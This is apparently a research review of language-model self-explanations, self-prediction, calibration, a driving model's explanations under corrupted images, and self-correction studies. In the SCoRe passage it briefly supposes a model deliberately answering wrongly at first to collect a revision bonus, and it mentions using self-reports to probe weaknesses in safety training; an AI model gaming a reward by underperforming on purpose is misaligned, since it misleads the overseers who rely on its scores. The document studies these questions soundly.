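An explanation can be useful without identifying the exact point at which the answer changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps another model to predict its behaviour. The predictor sees a question, the first model's answer, and a similar question. It guesses the answer to the similar question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

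gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The similar questions came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features, so the predictor could mostly apply the stated reasons and didn't have to guess what else the model believed.

The study used five predictors and covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations from every model helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

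In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when equal numbers were at risk. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

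*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that tests of this kind are unsuitable because a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran two of the models many times to estimate the effect of this randomness. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from using its explanations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore limits the possible score but accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

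### Does a model have an advantage over an outsider?

To test whether a model has privileged access to itself, researchers have another model make the same predictions or explain the same behavior, and see whether it does worse. They need this comparison because an explanation might help a predictor merely by being sensible, and any competent model could write one just as good.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The differences are statistically reliable but small, and the replacement explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the original gain.

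Part of the advantage may come from information the outsider didn't have. Most of these models write out their reasoning before answering and can draw on it when they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models don't write out their reasoning, and they still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a larger advantage after training. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. An explainer model had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to make these predictions. They also trained explainers to predict what happens when activations from one run replace those in another, and to describe which inputs activate a given "feature". A feature is a direction in a model's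 internal activations that might respond to city names, for example.

| Prediction | Same model | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of removing a hint, on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | Llama-3.1-8B: 58.1% |
| Effect of replacing activations, in Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | Llama-3.1-8B: 54.1% |
| Descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B (score out of 100) | 76.2 | Llama-3-8B: 77.0; Llama-3.1-70B: 74.1; Qwen3-8B: 70.3 |

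Qwen3-8B was easily trained to predict the effect of the hint, but without that training it was correct only 8.9% of the time. Before training, it nearly always predicted that removing the hint would make no difference, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change.

Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's features as well as the target did itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse. When the translation between the two models' activations was prepared less carefully, the larger model's score fell to 63.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the score depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. If so, the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. The target stayed fixed while a separate copy learned to explain it, so an engineer could put such a self-model in an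 outside monitor, provided the monitor was a copy or close relative of the target.

Models may also have some advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used four tasks and forbade the models to reason in writing, so that they couldn't work out an answer on the page and then report it. The models had to:

- predict a particular word, between the first and the tenth, of their own reply
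- predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma if they could reason about it first
- identify which of five versions of a question had produced a given reply
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model could guess a secret word

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but some tasks reveal more than others. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues, so those scores barely distinguish between models. A copy of a model may also guess the model's clues well because both make the same associations, even if neither represents anything about itself.

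Zeng and colleagues report less favourable results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to estimate how often an edit would change an answer. The trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, although self-prediction did have an advantage when they compared Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether the explainer and the target are the same model. They interpret the gains from training as better prediction of behaviour, not as evidence of privileged access.

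The studies differ in their questions as well as their results. Li and colleagues used one kind of hint and tens of thousands of training examples, while Zeng and colleagues used many kinds of edit and, for Llama, between about 1,100 and 1,300 examples per task. A model may learn to use its own inner workings only when the task is narrow enough and the examples are plentiful, but this is a guess, because no study has varied these factors one at a time.

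A model can also have privileged access to itself without storing any facts about itself. To predict its answer, it can compute the answer internally and report it instead of acting on it. An outsider with different weights can't do this as accurately. A report made this way should also stay accurate when the model changes.

### Do self-reports keep up when behaviour changes?

A self-model is of little use after a perturbation if it still describes the system as it was before. Training a language model to explain itself could easily produce an outdated self-model. Researchers record the model's behaviour, turn the record into explanations, and train the model on them, but this training also changes its behaviour. If the behaviour changes on 20% of examples, a model that reproduces the recorded explanations perfectly will be wrong about itself on those examples.

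Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens, mainly with Qwen3-8B. They used three tasks in which part of the prompt might influence the model improperly. In one, a multiple-choice question came with a hint. In another, the model judged whether someone in a personal dispute was at fault, with the story framed in either the first or the third person. In the last, it decided whether to refuse a request from a user in a stated role. The model learned to predict how its response would differ without the hint or framing. Training minimised

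L = L_explain + λ·D

where L_explain is the error in reproducing the recorded explanations and D measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original. The weight λ controls how strongly training holds the behaviour in place.

With λ = 1, the behaviour still drifted somewhat, and the self-reports followed it. On examples where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's report matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals, even though every explanation in its training described the old behaviour. With λ = 0, the behaviour drifted further, and the reports fitted the original model better than the current one. Even λ = 0.005 was enough to make reports follow the current behaviour.

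Guo and colleagues tested why holding the model's behaviour in place helps by rewriting the training explanations at every step, so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The model's reports matched its current behaviour when at least 70% of the explanations were right, and became inaccurate at 60% or below. In all these runs, its behaviour agreed with the original model's only about half the time. The reports' accuracy therefore depended on how well the explanations fitted the model at that moment, and staying close to the original model helped only because the explanations came from it.

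The 70% threshold probably isn't general. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Qwen's reports still fitted Qwen better than they fitted Llama, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations may do less damage than random errors because the two models are similar. A test with different learning rates also produced evidence that agreement with current behaviour isn't the only factor.

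Guo and colleagues then deliberately changed the model's behaviour by training it to answer multiple-choice questions in an invented vocabulary. The explanations in its training still covered only ordinary questions. The model predicted the effect of removing a hint with 90.5% accuracy on the invented questions, and with 79.8% accuracy on other invented questions that it hadn't seen. A version without this extra training predicted the new model's behaviour only at chance. Reports also matched changes in behaviour caused by more realistic training, including training on emotionally warm replies, which makes a model more inclined to agree with the user.

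The self-report probably reuses the computation that produces the behaviour. The researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another and measured the effect on both its answer and its self-report. Across the places they tested, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ = 0, whose reports didn't follow its behaviour.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's self-model can survive a change in the model. However, the model was still being trained to explain itself while other training changed its behaviour. This matters for brittleness because a deployed system is more likely to change after its training on explanations has ended, for instance when a developer retrains it for a new purpose. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of influence on its answers.

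### Predicting an answer and knowing that it is wrong

A model can predict its own answer perfectly without detecting that the answer is wrong. For example, if a misleading hint makes a model answer B, and the model predicts its answer by running the same computation, it will correctly predict B, but the prediction will contain no sign that B is wrong. To notice a likely failure, the model also needs an estimate of its own accuracy, usually a confidence score.

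Confidence can make a system more reliable by telling it when to abstain. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and abstaining scores 0, then answering with probability p of being right is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80% gains 0.2 points per answer by answering such questions. But suppose the questions change so that it is right only 60% of the time, while its confidence stays at 80%. It continues to answer and now loses 0.6 points each time. Abstention protects a system from distribution shift only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

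In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated there, meaning that they didn't match how often the models were right. Those models are now old, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues still describe the calibration of language models as inconsistent. In a first test, though, they found that explanations given with higher confidence were also more helpful to predictors. If that holds after a shift, low confidence could be a warning about both the answer and the explanation.

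A confidence score can also stay the same despite the shift. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded the camera images of a driving model and found that it stated its reasons just as confidently as before. It might say that the lane ahead was clear whether the image was perfect or badly corrupted, so a monitor could not tell from its wording when to hand over control. But the reasons themselves often changed, and the researchers tested whether these changes could serve as a warning instead.

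### When a driving model's explanation changes

The driving model Alpamayo R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces a short explanation and a planned path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used 1,996 recorded driving scenes and eight kinds of image corruption: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, a dark image and a bright one. They fixed the random seed, so any difference between the clean and corrupted runs came from the images. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car in front to keeping in lane because nothing needed attention.

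The planned path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when at least one word changed. Using averages for each of the eight kinds of corruption, the reported correlation between how many explanations changed and how far the paths moved is 0.99. For individual scenes the correlation was 0.53, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved.

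These distances measure how far the path moved from the model's own path for the clean image, not from the route the car actually took. They can't be average distances between the two paths, because their mean over all the scenes is about 10 metres. Both paths were on average about 2 metres from the actual route, so they were at most about 4 metres apart on average. The paper defines the measure as the combined difference over the whole path. If that means all 64 points together, 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres at a typical point, and the researchers' 5-metre safety limit corresponds to about 0.6 metres. Under the heaviest noise, the average error against the actual route rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, so many of the altered paths must have been about as good as the originals.

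| Corruption | Explanations changed | Unsafe movements detected | False alarms among safe cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightest noise | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Dark image | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

A changed explanation worked best as an alarm when the corruption was mild, and raised many more false alarms under the heaviest noise. The test doesn't show that such an alarm would work on the road, because it compares each explanation with the one for a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. If the car had one, it could compare the two planned paths directly and detect every large change without using the explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their test isn't a working monitor, and suggest comparing explanations from one moment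 to the next instead. That version would need to work better than a simple check for sudden changes in the planned path, or for noise in the image.

### Did the explanation cause the error?

The explanation and the path could change together because a bad explanation misdirects the car, or because both depend on the same corrupted image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational and point out that the parts of the model that produce the explanation and the path may share information without one controlling the other.

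The model's average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres when its explanations were suppressed, so producing an explanation seems to improve the path. But the model could generate up to 512 units of text with explanations and only one without, so the benefit could come from the extra computation, as it could with chain of thought.

Explanations were associated with better paths by about the same amount in every condition, including when nothing was wrong, so these results do not show that explaining made the model more robust. Between clean images and the heaviest noise, the error grew by 0.22 metres both with and without explanations. The researchers report that errors grew 15% more slowly with explanations across the four noise levels, but that comparison leaves out the clean images.

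A direct way to test whether a driving model's explanation affects its planned path is to change the explanation and keep the image the same. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes such a test on two models, OpenREAD and a later version of Alpamayo. The test inserted explanations calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its images or the car's recent motion. The explanation had no measurable effect on the Alpamayo version in any condition, and it had a slight effect on OpenREAD only when the model had no images.

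*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports more mixed results from four driving models. The link between a model's explanation and its planned path varied by model and was often weaker than the text suggested. In AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on the presence and wording of an explanation than on the manoeuvre it described. When the researchers removed an object from the image, models could revise their explanations sensibly but still plan a path that didn't carry out the manoeuvre they described.

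In Alpamayo R1, then, the changed explanation was most likely a sign of the failure rather than its cause. This conclusion rests partly on R1's similarity to the later version, because nobody has run the insertion test on R1 itself. A changed explanation can still be used to trigger a repair, but correcting its text would probably not correct the path.

### Does training for self-knowledge improve the task?

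The most direct test of the claim about brittleness would be to train a language model to predict itself and then measure its performance on ordinary tasks after a shift. None of the studies above does this. They measure whether the predictions or explanations improve, and sometimes whether the improvement carries over to new questions about the model.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Meta's Llama 2, to explain their own answers. They first found the input word that most influenced each answer by blanking out the words one at a time. They then trained the model to name that word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer. When the larger model judged whether short messages were positive or negative, its success at naming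 a word that affected its answer rose from 14% to 26%, and its success at changing the answer by replacing a word rose from 30% to 60%. Training in one kind of explanation also improved the others, though a few combinations of task and explanation got worse.

Accuracy on the tasks themselves didn't change significantly. Doi and colleagues measured it on the same kinds of text as before, so it might still have changed on unfamiliar text. But a model can become better at explaining its answers without giving better ones. Asking for explanations may even reduce accuracy, as it did in studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

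Training can improve self-prediction more broadly. Zeng and colleagues rewarded three models for correct predictions about themselves on questions from about 100 datasets, and all three improved on datasets left out of the training. Training on longer conversations, where the model had to predict how a judge would score its behaviour after an edit, improved two of the models on the original benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse. These tests are useful for studying distribution shift because they include unfamiliar types of question, but they still measure only the accuracy of the self-model.

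A test of robustness would need a change in conditions after training and a control like the random explanations that Lampinen and colleagues gave some of their agents. One group of language models would learn to predict its own behaviour, while another would train on the same number of predictions that didn't match its behaviour. Researchers would then test both groups with misleading hints or unfamiliar questions.

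People or other programs might also use a model's self-reports to improve it. In preliminary studies, Zeng and colleagues tried using self-reports to improve prompts and to search for weaknesses in models' safety training. The reports sometimes contained useful ideas to try, but the effects were small and depended on the setting.

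## Tests of language models that repair their own answers

A language model that reviews its own answer may repair a mistake, but it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but some used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop, and others didn't account for the extra attempts. Training has since made models better at repair, but that doesn't show that they have more self-knowledge, because checking an answer may require only knowledge of the problem.

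### When revising pays

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. On review, it repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share w of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)·r − p·w.

With p = 0.8, r = 0.2 and w = 0.05, the model starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000. It repairs 40 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 40 of the 800 right ones, so it still has 800 right answers after the review.

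A stronger model with the same r and w would become less accurate by reviewing its answers. At p = 0.95, it would gain 1 percentage point from repairs and lose 4.75 from spoiled answers. Because it has so few wrong answers to repair, it could spoil no more than about 1.1% of its right answers and still break even, so it would need to judge its own errors better than a weaker model does.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the formula is exact for any set of questions, whatever happens inside the model. Revising raises accuracy only if r is greater than w multiplied by p/(1 − p), which is 3 when accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

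More rounds of review don't necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if r and w stay constant, accuracy approaches r/(r + w), whatever its starting value. With the rates above, the limit is 0.8. A model that starts at 0.95 falls to about 0.91 after one round and 0.88 after two, while one that starts at 0.5 rises toward 0.8. In practice the rates probably change between rounds, since the errors that remain after one review may be harder to find in the next.

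Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, fit this pattern. When five models that didn't reason at length before answering reviewed their answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. Their scores fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where they had more right answers to lose, and by 1.1% on hard ones. In about 70% of the cases where a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it had mistakenly identified an error.

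### Early gains that depended on the right answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reran two earlier methods that had produced large gains. In both, the original experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. The model could therefore revise only wrong answers, which makes w zero because it had no chance to spoil a right one.

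Huang and colleagues tested the models with and without this help. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer and answered the question again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of review.

| Model and questions | First answer | Reviewed with help | Reviewed without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
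| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

A gain made with this help is weak evidence that a model can repair its own answers. On the common-sense questions, most of GPT-3.5's gain could have come from guessing. Each question has five options, and the model had up to two more tries. Picking at random from the untried options would repair half the wrong answers and raise the score from 75.8% to about 88%.

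Without the help, GPT-3.5 often abandoned right answers to the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review an answer makes it more likely to choose another. Accuracy still fell when they tried other wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2.

Scores before and after a review don't show how many answers changed in each direction. In its first round of review without help, GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 school mathematics questions. Reitich calculates that it could have repaired between 0 and 9 of its wrong answers, and so must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. A study of self-correction should therefore report repaired and spoiled answers separately.

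Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from poor instructions in the original prompt. In an earlier study, self-correction had raised scores on a writing task from 44 to 67, but the request for a revision had explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and the revised ones scored 75.1.

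The same study also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On school mathematics, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### Repairing programs with the help of tests

Outside help is more realistic for programs, because developers often have tests before they have a correct program. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write Python programs and ran tests on the programs. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong, and wrote a new version.

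The comparison method used the same tests but had the model write more programs from scratch. Olausson and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of programs, and saw the same overall trends when they counted the amount of text generated instead. Since both methods could detect failures equally well, any difference came from diagnosing and repairing failed programs.

Repairing failed programs sometimes worked better than writing new ones, but only slightly. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for a problem and repaired each failed one once, its success rate was 5% higher than when it wrote 20 new programs. When it wrote only two and repaired each failed one up to ten times, its success rate was 3% lower than when it wrote 22 new programs. Varied first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of the same program, perhaps because a varied set was more likely to include a program that was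 nearly right.

Better explanations of the failures made a larger difference. When human programmers explained what was wrong with GPT-4's programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. The tests had already detected the failures, so GPT-4's main weakness was diagnosing them.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with teaching self-correction through examples of successful corrections. Some models learned to leave their first answers almost unchanged. Others learned to repair the mistakes in the examples, which came from the model before training, but not the mistakes they made afterwards, because training had itself caused a distribution shift.

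A test on code shows the effect of this shift. One model trained on examples repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs that another model had written, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired by a model trained with Kumar and colleagues' method. But when each model revised its own programs, the model trained on examples lost 1.8 percentage points, while the one trained with their method gained 12.2.

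Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. This teaches it to revise without changing the mistakes it has to revise.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α·(second reward − first reward).

If a right answer earns 1 point and α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, and spoiling a right answer loses 1. This scoring discourages the model from simply repeating its first answer, but it could also encourage the model to answer wrongly at first to collect the bonus. That apparently didn't happen in mathematics, where the first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

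Kumar and colleagues report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. Converted to r and w, their results are:

| Task and model | First → second answer (% right) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6 → 41.4 | 10% | 30% |
| Mathematics, after training | 60.0 → 64.4 | 15% | 2% |
| Code, before training | 53.7 → 56.7 | 17% | 9% |
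| Code, after training | 52.4 → 64.6 | 32% | 6% |

In mathematics, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones, so the model had mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. In code, most of the improvement came from repairing more wrong answers.

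The trained model had no access to right answers during the tests, so its corrections were intrinsic. But its training required right answers, which limits the method to tasks where someone can check the answers.

### Missing an error in one's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in the user's message in one condition and in the model's own reply in the other, as if the model had just written it. The easiest errors included the statement that 1 + 1 is 3.

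If a model reaches the right answer in a share A of cases when the error is the user's, and in a share B when it appears to be its own, its "blind spot" is

1 − B/A.

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. These models often failed to correct their own errors even though they had the knowledge to do so.

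Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. For Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without lengthy reasoning, it raised the average success rate with planted errors from 12% to 87%. With lengthy reasoning turned on and no added word, the rate was 84%.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning and can backtrack before they answer, had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes this to the many examples of correction in their training data. In two datasets for reasoning models, words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are common: the typical example contains 30 such words in one dataset and 170 in the other. The typical example in datasets for ordinary models contains none. Training an ordinary model on about 5,300 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76% on mathematics tests, even though almost none of the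 examples were about mathematics.

The blind spot may occur simply because the model can stop writing after an error at the end of its own reply, rather than because it fails to doubt itself. It has to reply to a user's message, which gives it a chance to correct any error there. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of where it comes in the conversation. The word "Wait" may help largely because it makes the model continue.

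Tests with planted errors also overstate how well models can correct errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the other errors as someone else's didn't help, and the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch them.

Backtracking can also reinforce a model's errors. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models did this as they reflected on them, and remained highly confident.

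### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The other tasks in the table below are a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The rates of repair and spoiling are calculated from the shares that Stav and colleagues report.

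| Task and model | Before → after (% right) | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74% | 0% |
| Formulas, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Formulas, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 20% | 38% |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 11% | 8% |
| Reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 → 85.1 | 25% | 3% |
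| Expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% | 63% |

These models could improve their answers by reviewing them, especially when the answers were easy to check. Across types of reasoning problem, gains also tended to be larger where other language models had rated the answers easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

But a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may still raise its score by revising them, when few of its first answers are right. On the expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved significantly, because it had started with so few right answers.

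Stav and colleagues didn't compare having the model review its answer with sampling more answers using the same amount of compute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making a second attempt rather than from checking the first.

Models that detect more of their errors don't always repair more of them, either. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on the school mathematics problems they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% as wrong and repaired 29%. A model can apparently fix an answer by solving the problem again without first detecting a mistake. GPT-3.5's detection rate may also overstate its ability to detect errors, because Li didn't ask the models to judge their correct solutions, and a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

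Li argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors, because DeepSeek's model, the most accurate of the three, repaired the smallest share of its errors (17%). The evidence is weak, since that model made only 30 errors and repaired five. If 17% is right, though, the accounting rule implies that the model, with an accuracy of 94%, could change at most 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones before reviewing lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5, with an accuracy of 66%, could change almost 14%.

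### Review or more attempts?

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-repair with repeated sampling when both generate the same amount of text, a comparison that many earlier studies lacked. Mirzaei counted all the text a self-repair method generated, including criticism and reflection. The alternative method used the same amount of text to generate independent solutions and took the most common answer. The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests.

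No method reliably beat voting with the same amount of compute in any of 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With the largest model, for example, Self-Refine scored 66.7% on the harder test, compared with 73.0% for voting.

In another experiment, the model wrote eight solutions, and Mirzaei compared the one it judged best with the most common answer among the eight. Both methods used the same solutions and the same amount of compute.

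| Model size | Easier test: model's choice | Easier test: vote | Harder test: model's choice | Harder test: vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The two smaller models would have done better without judging their own work. For the largest model, the difference could be due to chance. An even larger model might choose better than a vote, but Mirzaei didn't test one.

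*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from review. A model writes eight solutions. It then continues, criticises and rewrites each one four times before taking a vote. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% on a mathematics test with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions.

Both methods in that comparison start with eight solutions, but the revisions raise the number of calls to the model from 8 to 104 per problem. The revision method scored 55.6% without the criticism step, so most of its advantage came from repeated rewriting. Part of the advantage may also reflect a weak starting point, since this model got only 26.2% right with a single attempt. Mirzaei's version of the same size, trained to follow instructions, got 44.1% on a sample from the same set of problems.

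Two comparisons suggest that once a model has been trained to correct its answers, correction can help more than another attempt. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways to use 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16, correcting each once, and then voting raised it by 10.5. *PAG* (2025), which describes a small model trained to verify and correct its own solutions, reports that voting after one round of correction beat plain voting with four times as many solutions. Both comparisons count solutions, not the amount of text generated, so they don't fully settle which method uses less computation.

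### Errors in long tasks

Recovery should matter more for agents, which are language models that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it reviews each step and repairs half its mistakes, it succeeds 61% of the time. But if the review also turns 1% of its correct steps into mistakes, its success rate falls to 22%, which is worse than with no review.

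An agent often can't use repeated sampling as a substitute for recovering from errors. A program can solve a mathematics problem eight times and take a vote, but voting won't restore a file that an agent has deleted by mistake. Starting again also means repeating more work as the task gets longer. But an agent often receives outside information, such as an error message from a tool, that makes errors easier to detect.

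Outside information can make a model's revisions worse. Reitich gave a model 357 programs that already passed their tests and asked it to revise them. It broke 28. When it also received another model's material, which was meant to help, it broke 100.

The word games in Stav and colleagues' study are a little closer to an agent's work because they required a series of moves. In Wordle, which gives feedback after each guess, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite raised its score from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1 by reviewing its guesses before making them. In Codenames, a game of word associations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. It replaced its clues almost automatically instead of picking out the bad ones.

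None of these experiments made a tool fail partway through a long task, so they don't show how well agents recover from such failures. Mineault and colleagues' evidence from long tasks suggests that models improved mainly by making fewer mistakes, not by recovering better. A direct test would break a tool or change a file at a known step and count how often the agent completed the task. In tasks where restarting is possible, it would also need to compare recovery with restarting, using the same resources for each.

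### How much of this is self-knowledge?

Checking whether values satisfy a logical formula requires a model to know the formula, but not to know anything about itself. The largest gains in Stav and colleagues' tests therefore provide little evidence that self-models help.

The experiments on code suggest that knowledge of the problem can matter more than a model's access to its own workings. Olausson and colleagues replaced Code Llama's explanations of its failed programs with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Code Llama repaired more programs at every budget they tried. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no privileged access to Code Llama, but they were better programmers. The result doesn't rule out a small advantage for self-review over review by an equally capable model.

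In two models, Tsui found a pattern of activations that distinguished errors in the model's own reply from errors in a user's message. Shifting the activations toward the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. If the pattern represents who wrote the text, information that the text was their own may have made the models worse at correcting it.

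Self-knowledge could help a model decide which answers to review. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that, for both kinds, review corrects 20% of its wrong answers (r = 0.2) and spoils 5% of its right ones (w = 0.05). Reviewing every answer raises its overall accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points. Reviewing only the hard questions raises it by 3.75 points, because the model no longer spoils correct answers to easy questions. The model needs well-calibrated confidence to tell which questions are hard for it.

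An engineer could try to make the same decision from outside, by measuring which kinds of question benefit from review. Reitich tried this with school mathematics problems, but easily observed features of the questions explained only a little of the variation in r and w. A model's own confidence might explain more of it if it captured something those features miss.

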